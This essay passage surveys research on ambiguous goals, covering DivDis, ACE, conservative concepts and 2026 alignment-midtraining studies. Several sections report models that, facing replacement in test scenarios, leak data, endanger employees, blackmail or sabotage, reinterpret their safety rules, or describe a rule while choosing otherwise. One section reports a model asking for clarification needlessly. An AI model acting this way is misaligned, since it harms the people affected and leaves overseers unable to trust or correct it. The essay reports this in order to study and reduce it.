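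Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a method called DivDis. Their illustration is a set of photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A network could classify by animal or by background. DivDis works in two stages:

1. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must give the right labels for the training photographs, while on unlabelled new photographs the heads' answers must be as close as possible to statistically independent.
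2. It finds the new photographs on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

One photograph of a cow in the desert can then be enough to show whether the learner should use the animal or the background. The researchers didn't aim for maximum disagreement between heads, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the new photographs would still be using the same feature.

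One test of DivDis used bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set was over water and every landbird was over land. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble (a group of separately trained networks). Using the same kind of questions to pick the best member of the ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, so the questions helped only when the right candidate was available. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. It also scored 90.4% at detecting tumours in images from a hospital that wasn't in the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five rival methods.

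By making its heads independent, DivDis implicitly assumes a certain rate of disagreement between the concepts. If half the new photographs show cows, half show grass, and the two vary independently, a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds will disagree about half of them. But if only one cow in a hundred is in the desert, making the heads independent will create disagreements that have nothing to do with animals or backgrounds.

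Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the share of new cases on which the concepts disagree the mix rate. Their method, ACE, assumes only that the mix rate is at least some chosen minimum. With two classifiers, it works like this:

1. Train both classifiers to fit the labelled examples.
2. For each unlabelled case, calculate the probability of each way of disagreeing. If one classifier gives "cow" 70% and the other gives it 40%, the probability of "cow, camel" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and that of "camel, cow" is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.
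3. Select the cases with the highest probabilities. With 1,000 cases and a minimum mix rate of 10%, this could be the top 50 for each way of disagreeing.
4. Train the classifiers to disagree more confidently about those cases, without pushing them to disagree about the rest. Then repeat from step 2.

The researchers compared ACE with DivDis and with D-BAT, which tries to maximize disagreement, on six sets of images or text. DivDis did best when the true mix rate was 50%, and D-BAT did best when it was 100%. ACE beat both when its assumed minimum rate was correct and fairly close to the true rate, but a minimum of 50% worked badly when the true rate was lower. The researchers used the true labels to match each classifier to a concept, so the results show whether the right candidate was present, not how easily a person could have picked it.

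They also tested ACE on detecting tampering, including a version of the diamond in the vault. Nobody tampers with the sensors when the diamond is safe, so where the two classifiers disagree, the one to trust is the one that answers "no diamond". This rule picks the right classifier without asking anyone. The best method on the vault beat ACE there by at most one percentage point, and it also beat ACE on the other test. Aligned AI had earlier reported in *CoinRun* that an ACE agent solved that game's misplaced-coin problem.

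### Newer ways to expose a rival

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for rival concepts by changing the training games. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high regret will find such levels and can edit them to make more. Versions that could edit levels more flexibly did better. In the game with keys and chests, though, two versions did badly when the program had to estimate regret. The method also needs a reward function that is already correct on the unusual levels, which developers often don't have.

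*DIVERSE* starts with a trained image classifier and, without retraining it, searches for variants that are about as accurate but give different answers. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read unlabelled training texts and propose superficial patterns that a classifier might be using. Each proposal includes a plain description and a short piece of code that tests any text for the pattern. People can understand these rival rules, but the language model has to judge which patterns are unnecessary for the task, which requires a good grasp of the intended concept.

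*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks inside image classifiers instead. It flags a feature as spurious if the model relies on it heavily but the feature rarely appears with the class in a set of test images. The method would flag grass as spurious for cows if the images included enough cows away from grass. But if every strawberry in the images were red, it would count redness as a genuine cause of the classification.

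Finding a misleading feature doesn't remove it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one require labels that mark which examples contain the misleading feature, so somebody must already have identified it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need these labels and reports better results than earlier methods, including on medical data of the kind that causes emergent misalignment.

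### Too many rivals to list

The tests of DivDis and ACE mostly involved two concepts that the researchers had chosen. Examples of a real goal fit more concepts than that, and the work of comparing them grows quickly. Two classifiers can disagree about a yes/no question in two ways, but ten can disagree in 1,022. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that adding more classifiers didn't fix the main weaknesses of these methods, and that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may learn to disagree because of features irrelevant to the task.

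Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems, and thinks getting the right concept onto the list may be harder than choosing it. He says that if an AI system is unsure whether its developers want happy people or videos of happy people, most of the problem is already solved.

Daniel Filan, interviewing Armstrong, raised a version of Goodman's problem. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. If someone has always wanted more money in the bank, their past behaviour doesn't rule out that they will want less once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless something hints at them, because human values don't generally flip for no reason and people would say they don't want theirs to.

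That is a sensible reply, but the system then has to get people's sense of what is relevant from somewhere. Armstrong's rule also removes only absurd candidates, so it can't decide between "red" and "ripe", which are both normal things to want in a strawberry.

### Staying close to the examples

A system could avoid many questions by acting only in clear cases. Taylor and colleagues call this using a conservative concept. Suppose developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may include extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest concept includes only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, none of which the system can copy exactly. The developers want a concept between these two, which would lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

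One proposal is to count something as a screwdriver only if every plausible candidate concept includes it. With the trainer's blocks, this rule would accept only those that are both red and round. It would keep the robot from fetching a red cube by mistake, but the robot would also leave red cubes behind if the trainer meant "red". Likewise, if one in ten ripe strawberries is white, a cautious picker trained on red ones would leave a tenth of the crop unpicked.

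It is also hard to say what "close" means. A system that searches for the object its classifier is most confident about tends to find strange cases that fool the classifier. Requiring new objects to be indistinguishable from the examples may be too strict, because a system can often detect differences that it can't avoid, such as a slightly different shade of paint on the handle. Taylor and colleagues leave open whether people's intuitions about conservative concepts correspond to a single kind of concept.

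Caution about applying a concept can also be dangerous. Suppose a rescue robot finds someone whose heart has stopped. It will give up on the patient if it is cautious about calling people alive, but continue treatment if it is cautious about calling people dead. Its developers have to decide whether it is worse to abandon a living patient or to treat a dead one, and they can't learn that from the examples of living and dead people.

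Armstrong suggests a different way to be conservative, which is to act on a mixture of the candidates. Suppose a system has ten units of resources to divide between making people happy and making videos of happy people. Each unit spent on people is worth 1 under one candidate, and each unit spent on videos is worth 2 under the other. If the system maximizes the sum of the two values, it will spend everything on videos. If it maximizes the sum of their logarithms, it will spend five units on each, because the first few units spent on either add much more than later ones.

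Some people would then be happier whichever candidate was right, though half the resources would go on videos that nobody wanted. But a mixture can't help when the candidates are opposites, such as when a high bank balance is good under one and bad under the other. Armstrong accepts this, and describes the mixture as a placeholder rather than a complete method.

### Extending the concept as people would

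The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues that advanced AI systems will face many cases that they can neither avoid nor pass on to people. In Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when an emotional appeal is. An AI system that can predict how a person will react to anything it says will meet this question constantly, and Carlsmith gives three reasons why it may be unable to ask:

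- The situation may be too complicated for people to understand.
- There may not be time.
- The way the system puts the question may determine the answer. If one wording would get a yes and another a no, choosing the wording may itself be manipulative.

Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and he regards philosophy as practice at this. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, and then test it on the case of someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. The philosopher then adjusts the principle, or sometimes the judgement about the case, until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

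The method people use to extend examples to new cases may be specific to humans. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to decide whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People may still care that an AI system extends it the way they would, even if they can't describe how they do it.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of such philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* also says superintelligent systems may be philosophically competent by default. To encourage the right disposition, Carlsmith suggests training on good examples of people extending a concept in practice, having people and other AI systems evaluate the reasoning, and studying how AI systems change their views when given a chance to reflect.

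But examples of good philosophy can also leave new cases undecided, because two methods of extending concepts could agree about every case in the training data and still disagree about a form of persuasion that nobody has invented yet. Armstrong has the same difficulty, since judging whether a concept has extrapolated well depends on values, and those values have to extrapolate too. One commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* adds that feedback from people is slow and expensive, and that there is nothing trustworthy to check it against.

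Carlsmith replies to such worries that the match doesn't need to be perfect. A system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty can still be honest in the cases that matter, particularly if it isn't trying to be as honest as possible, since maximising tends to lead to strange cases. Killing everyone is also easy to recognise as wrong without sophisticated philosophy. This is a good reason not to demand a complete theory of every concept before building anything. The reply helps least with manipulation, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, people will depend on systems that could manipulate them even while they research how to make such systems safer.

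### When people have no settled answer

Sometimes people haven't yet worked out how to extend a concept to a new case, so there is no human practice for a system to learn. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* describes three ways new technology can cause this. People may have no concept that fits, have several and not know which to use, or have one that seems to fit but no longer expresses what they value.

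*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of "transparency", which developers might try to train into a system by rewarding clear explanations of its reasoning. If the system becomes good at inventing plausible explanations, "transparent" could mean that an explanation is clear or that it is faithful to what the system did. "Consent" can similarly mean explicit agreement or agreement without manipulation. The paper argues that retraining on new preferences won't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems right until people notice the ambiguity. They can then ask specifically for faithful explanations, although they may still find them hard to recognise.

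People may also notice a split and disagree about it. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that philosophical traditions conflict so much that many of them must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce all of them with their disagreements, or find some compromise. Carlsmith takes no strong position on whose philosophy an AI system should follow and compares that question to the question of whose values it should have.

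Some unsettled cases may matter less than they seem to. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a computer pattern that copies itself is alive. Carlsmith thinks that whatever makes this doubtful may also make the pattern less valuable. That is plausible for the pattern, but not for pigs or embryos, whose interests could be very important even if people never agree on how to classify them.

Armstrong also mentions the option of not creating difficult cases. He says human rights have been fairly easy to extend, partly because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals. If many Neanderthals were still alive, it would be much harder to say who has which rights. People can choose not to create a species that would close the gap, but they can't avoid the question of embryos this way, because embryos already exist.

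## Does adding a description remove the ambiguity?

If a robot has seen only red strawberries, its trainer could look for a white one to label, but it would be quicker to say "I mean the ripe ones". If the robot understands "ripe", that description also covers varieties the trainer has never heard of. In 2026, several research groups tested how much such descriptions change what a language model learns from training. Some found large effects, while others found small or short-lived ones.

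### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) began with example chats in which an assistant expresses tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes could come from valuing things that are cheap and easy to find, or from valuing American things. The assistant might also just like cream cheese and have no wider values.

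The researchers wrote two model specs. One explained these tastes by affordability and the other explained them by American values. They then trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as follows:

1. Each copy trained on a varied collection of computer-written documents discussing one of the specs. This step comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, so the researchers call it model spec midtraining.
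2. Both copies went through fine-tuning on exactly the same cheese chats.
3. The researchers asked both copies about subjects that the chats never mentioned.

The copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each description picked out one of the values that fit the examples, as "I mean the colour" would for the trainer with the blocks.

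But documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. Li and colleagues found, over four training runs, that the documents worked better with the cheese chats than without them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured this difference directly:

(effect of the documents when cheese chats follow) − (effect of the documents when no cheese chats follow)

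If the documents raise a model's pro-American score by 0.10 on their own and by 0.25 when the model is also trained on the chats, the result is the difference, 0.15. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were too close to zero to tell. The results varied a lot between models. A Llama model's were 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo's were 0.01 and 0.20. A description that removes the ambiguity for one model may therefore have no effect on another, though each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance.

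### Giving reasons

Li and colleagues also tested behaviour that matters more to developers than cheese. In these tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple chats with one question and one answer, so they looked nothing like the tests. The researchers measured how often two open models took harmful actions:

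| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version of the model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, with 3% and 11% for the last row. Compared with the cheese experiment, this is much better evidence that a description can extend what a model learns from examples to situations unlike those in the examples.

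It is less clear that the description supplies anything that more examples couldn't. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. But on Qwen3-32B, enough examples with written-out reasoning did as well without the documents. Both methods brought harmful actions close to zero, so a harder test might show a difference between them. The written-out reasoning also includes some description of what the assistant is trying to do and why.

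The same researchers compared three ways of writing a spec. All three contained the same five rules, but one gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions made the models behave better. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

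| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule can fit several interpretations, just as examples can. A model told to protect the company might treat protecting itself from replacement as part of that goal. Stating the reason for the rule makes that interpretation harder to defend.

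Examples can also include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%.

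They then made new examples by instructing the assistant to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but now it tended to discuss its values. In one example, it decides not to alter performance data because that would falsify records, and plans to raise its concerns through proper channels. Training on the best set of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

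A likely explanation is that good conduct alone fits too many concepts. An assistant that doesn't sabotage its rival may be honest, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. Its stated reasons rule out the second possibility. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions could have improved the answers in other ways.

In the best examples, the user, rather than the AI system, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI system itself is tempted. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

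Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The narration included the characters' reasons and feelings, but the researchers don't know whether stories about kind AI characters would have worked without them.

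### Why other studies found less

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much weaker results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

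On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In chat tests, however, the copies with good and bad documents behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

Two features of the experiment help explain this. First, the documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had generated several for each of its own test questions. They described AI characters choosing well or badly in particular situations and gave the characters' reasons, but didn't set out a general spec. Second, OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the models saw no later examples of good conduct that the documents could help them interpret. Li and colleagues found that documents alone were far less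 effective than documents followed by examples. But the lack of later examples can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with documents and stories followed only by general chat training.

Later training can also wear away the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained another on questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then went through fine-tuning on unrelated examples, and the researchers scored them on 26 questions about the treatment of animals:

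| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents lost about 25 points, so much of its compassion did fade. But part of the gap closed because the other copy gained 11 points from examples that had nothing to do with animals. The test probably also measures a general ability to answer questions. The first comparison isn't quite fair either, since the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million.

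Unlike a spec with reasons, these documents presented concern for animals as something that sophisticated institutions take into account. Brazilek and Tidmarsh avoided telling the model to care about animals and hoped that repetition would build the association. They added the documents after the model had learned to be an assistant, which they suggest may explain why the effect faded in their study but lasted in *Alignment Pretraining*.

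Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the methods of Li's and Kutasov's teams to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on chats that showed the desired traits improved behaviour in all four alignment tests, and midtraining on documents about the traits improved it in most. But the researchers spent many weeks getting midtraining to work, and their early versions often damaged the model's other abilities. Models could list the traits before they reliably acted on them.

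The Google DeepMind researchers suspect that a short list of traits is a poor description because it leads to documents that force each trait into situations where it doesn't belong. Their best version explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them. Examples caused a similar problem. The researchers wrote some to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example seemed reasonable, but the model then asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?".

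The studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but descriptions generally worked best when they explained the intended behaviour and later examples supported them.

### When a few examples disagree

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when some of the later examples contradict the description. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading voyages. The dispatcher could follow a Charter, whose rules give priority to qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

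Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which the same crew was right by either standard. In a second version, the researchers replaced 164 of these, or 2%, with examples that supported the standard the documents had not described. The tests used cases where the Charter and profit led to different choices:

| Documents | All examples fit both standards | 2% of examples support the other standard |
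|---|---|---|
| Charter | Followed the Charter 90% of the time | 13% |
| Profit | Maximised profit 92% of the time | 46% |

A very small number of examples thus outweighed about 190 million tokens of description. For the copy trained on the Charter, profit fitted all 8,192 examples in the second version, while the Charter fitted only 8,028. A learner that uses examples as evidence therefore has a good reason to choose profit, just as it has a good reason to learn the labeller's judgement when the labeller makes predictable mistakes, so the result doesn't mean that the model simply ignored the description. It is still bad news for developers, who can hardly guarantee that fewer than 2% of their examples are misleading.

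Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. The copy trained on the Charter could describe the rules, and its answers favored them over profit about as often as before, even though it now usually chose the cheapest crew.

Descriptions gave more protection in the email tests. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. With 20% reversed, the rate with the documents was 67%, about the same as for the ordinary version of the model.

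The researchers also tested whether a description can teach rules that the examples leave out. Seven of the Charter's clauses can decide a choice, but the examples in this experiment, which followed the Charter, needed only five of them. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of the two clauses with general descriptions, so part of what the documents taught had come from the examples inside them.

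In a similar experiment, models learned an invented programming language called Python 4. After training on documents about the language, the largest model used four of its unusual rules in 75% of the tests that called for them. After further training on 1,024 examples that didn't involve those rules, it used them in 50%. The examples may have taught it that the rules were unnecessary, much as preschool children stopped looking for functions that a teacher hadn't shown them.

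The effect of a description also depends on the training method. In another model, the Charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points when the model learned by copying examples, but only 8 when it learned by trial and error without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The dispatch world is simple, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. But their results agree with those of a study by Cho and colleagues, which they summarise. That study found that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

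### How many examples is a description worth?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculate how many demonstrations a description can replace in a simple kind of task. A learner predicts a number from *d* measurements, such as the price of a crate of strawberries from its weight, sweetness and three other features. The right rule multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds up the products. Each demonstration gives one set of measurements and the correct answer with some random noise added.

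A description gives an estimate of every weight. Its precision is *c* = 1/τ², where τ is the typical error in each estimate, so a description that is usually within about 0.1 of the right weights has a precision of 100. A reliable description is one that is certain to be about the right task. Its value is the number of demonstrations that would reduce the learner's error by the same amount. If the learner starts with almost no idea of the weights, the calculation is short:

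- With the description alone, the average squared error is *d*/*c*.
- With *t* demonstrations alone, it is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1).
- These are equal when *t* = *c* + *d* + 1.

With five measurements and a precision of 100, a reliable description is therefore worth about 106 demonstrations. The extra *d* + 1 arises because random demonstrations give more information about some combinations of weights than others.

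Now suppose the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, perhaps because it is out of date. If *p* is the chance that it is about the right task, and the weights have a variance of τ₀² before the learner knows anything about them, the error with the description alone is:

[(1 − *p*²)τ₀² + *p*²τ²] × *d*

Nguyen and colleagues set τ₀² at 10. The error is then 50 with no description, 0.05 with a reliable one of precision 100, and about 9.5 with one that is 90% likely to be relevant. The learner can't tell when the description is wrong, and its large mistakes in those cases account for most of the average error. This lowers the description's value from 106 demonstrations to 4.7. Making it more precise barely helps, since a description with a precision of only 1 would be worth 4.1.

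Demonstrations restore much of the value, because they help show whether the description is about the right task:

| Description | Value with no demonstrations | Value after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and reliable | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, with a 10% chance of being about the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Vague but reliable | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Precise and reliable, but about only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

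The last row is probably the closest to a model spec, which covers some situations in detail and hardly mentions others. At first, nearly all the error comes from the weights that the description leaves out. Once demonstrations have supplied those, the description's precision about the other weights becomes useful. Adding a few examples to a description can therefore help much more than making it longer.

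The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including the assumption that a wrong description has nothing to do with the task. A real spec is more likely to be right about most things and wrong about a few. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover that case.

They also tested how well language models use descriptions. Each model had to estimate the average behind a set of numbers, given a description such as "Its mean was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510" and a stated spread. An ideal learner would learn as much from the most precise descriptions as from 34.6 demonstrations. Without written-out reasoning, no model gained even a third as much. With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost as well as the ideal learner. When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the ideal learner's gain fell to the equivalent of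 5.0 demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but gained only about 1 without it.

### When people teach better with words

People face the same choice when they teach each other. In the first experiment of *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), 416 people played games in which they taught concepts through either demonstrations or language. Language had the advantage when the concepts were complex. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern with simulated teachers and learners. Demonstrations worked better for easy tasks, but did worse as the tasks became harder, while language did better.

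This makes sense if a complex concept depends on several features. A trainer would have to choose many blocks carefully to show that only large red blocks and small round ones count, but could state that rule in one sentence.

A description helps only if the learner can perceive the features it mentions. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching with and without a full view of some objects shared by teacher and learner. With the full view, teachers wrote messages like "pink is high positive, turquoise circle is low positive", and about 24% of their words were for colours or shapes. Without it, that fell to about 2%, and they relied more on numbers and on relations between objects. People who taught by demonstration mostly played for the highest score in both cases, and their teaching suffered less when the full view was not shared.

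This is a reason to keep some examples when giving an AI system a goal, even if a description seems clear. If a robot's camera recorded only brightness, telling it "I mean the red ones" would not help, but a trainer who showed it some strawberries might soon notice that it was sorting them by something other than color.

### Does alignment require language?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that words are not merely convenient. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, claims that robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication, though communication alone doesn't guarantee it. The main argument has four steps:

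1. Aligning an AI system is a case of what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives another (the agent) a task to do on its behalf.
2. Such problems arise from gaps in information. With complete information, a principal could write a contract that controls an agent with different goals. Without it, even an agent with the same goals can do the wrong thing.
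3. The more complex the missing information, the more flexible the means of communicating it must be.
4. Language is uniquely flexible, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

For the second step, LaCroix gives the example of a game in which one player picks a number and both win if the other guesses it. The players want the same thing, but the guesser will usually fail unless the first player can communicate the number.

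The claim about contracts is the weakest part of the argument. A contract controls people because courts and employers can enforce it. Developers may know exactly what a system is doing and still be unable to make it do something else. The system may also have all the information it needs about what people want but not act on it, as when the dispatcher recited the Charter and chose the cheapest crew.

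LaCroix also considers whether a system could learn values from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. The objection is that too many reward functions fit any behaviour, which LaCroix considers effectively the same as Kripke's problem about following a rule. But Kripke's problem also applies to words, as in the case of "quount", so it can't show that language succeeds where behaviour fails.

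LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment, is much easier to accept. Asking people what they prefer is faster than watching them for months to find out. Language also lets people discuss cases that would be dangerous or impossible to demonstrate, so they can tell a model that blackmail is wrong without staging a real one.

### Words learned from examples

The most serious objection to relying on descriptions is that a language model learned the words in them from examples too. If examples can't settle what "ripe" applies to, it seems adding the word "ripe" can't settle it either. A similar regress threatens hybrid theories of reference, because every description needs words that already refer to something.

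The objection is correct that a description doesn't escape the problem of examples, but the examples behind a description can differ greatly from the ones the trainer shows. A robot's training photographs may show only red strawberries, while the texts from which a language model learned "ripe" also discuss green figs, yellow bananas and probably white strawberries. In those texts, fruit is often ripe without being red. When the trainer says "ripe", the robot can use evidence from all those other cases to interpret its photographs.

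In the blocks example, the trainer's four labels left sixteen candidate concepts. Adding the description "only the colour matters" leaves one, "red", if the robot learned the word "colour" from things whose colour varied separately from their shape and size. If everything red in its earlier training had also been round, the word would be as ambiguous as the labels.

A description therefore helps with a new case to the extent that people have already used its words for similar cases. It helps less when people have never had to distinguish two meanings of a word, as with "transparent" before systems could produce clear but unfaithful explanations of themselves. It can't rule out a meaning like "grue", which fits all past uses of "green". The model's inductive bias has to rule out that meaning, whether the model is given the word "green" or a set of emeralds.

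How much a system relies on descriptions also depends on its training. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks with descriptions that identified the right task 90% of the time. When tested with descriptions that were always right, the networks still gave them a weight of about 0.88 and got only 60% of the possible benefit. Nothing in a single description showed how far to trust it, so the networks used the reliability rate they had learned in training.

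Some philosophers think the words a language model produces have no meaning. LaCroix is sympathetic to this view but accepts that a purely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems. The cheese experiment supports the second point, at least for some models. Documents about affordability changed which goods a model preferred, which is the kind of effect a trainer needs, whether or not "affordable" refers to anything when the model uses it.

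A trainer can test the robot's understanding of "ripe" before relying on it, for example by asking about a few fruits whose colour is misleading. If the robot gets those wrong, the trainer can correct it or choose another word. But as the dispatcher's answers about the Charter showed, a system can describe a goal correctly and pursue a different one, so the trainer should also put some white strawberries in the field and see which ones the robot picks.
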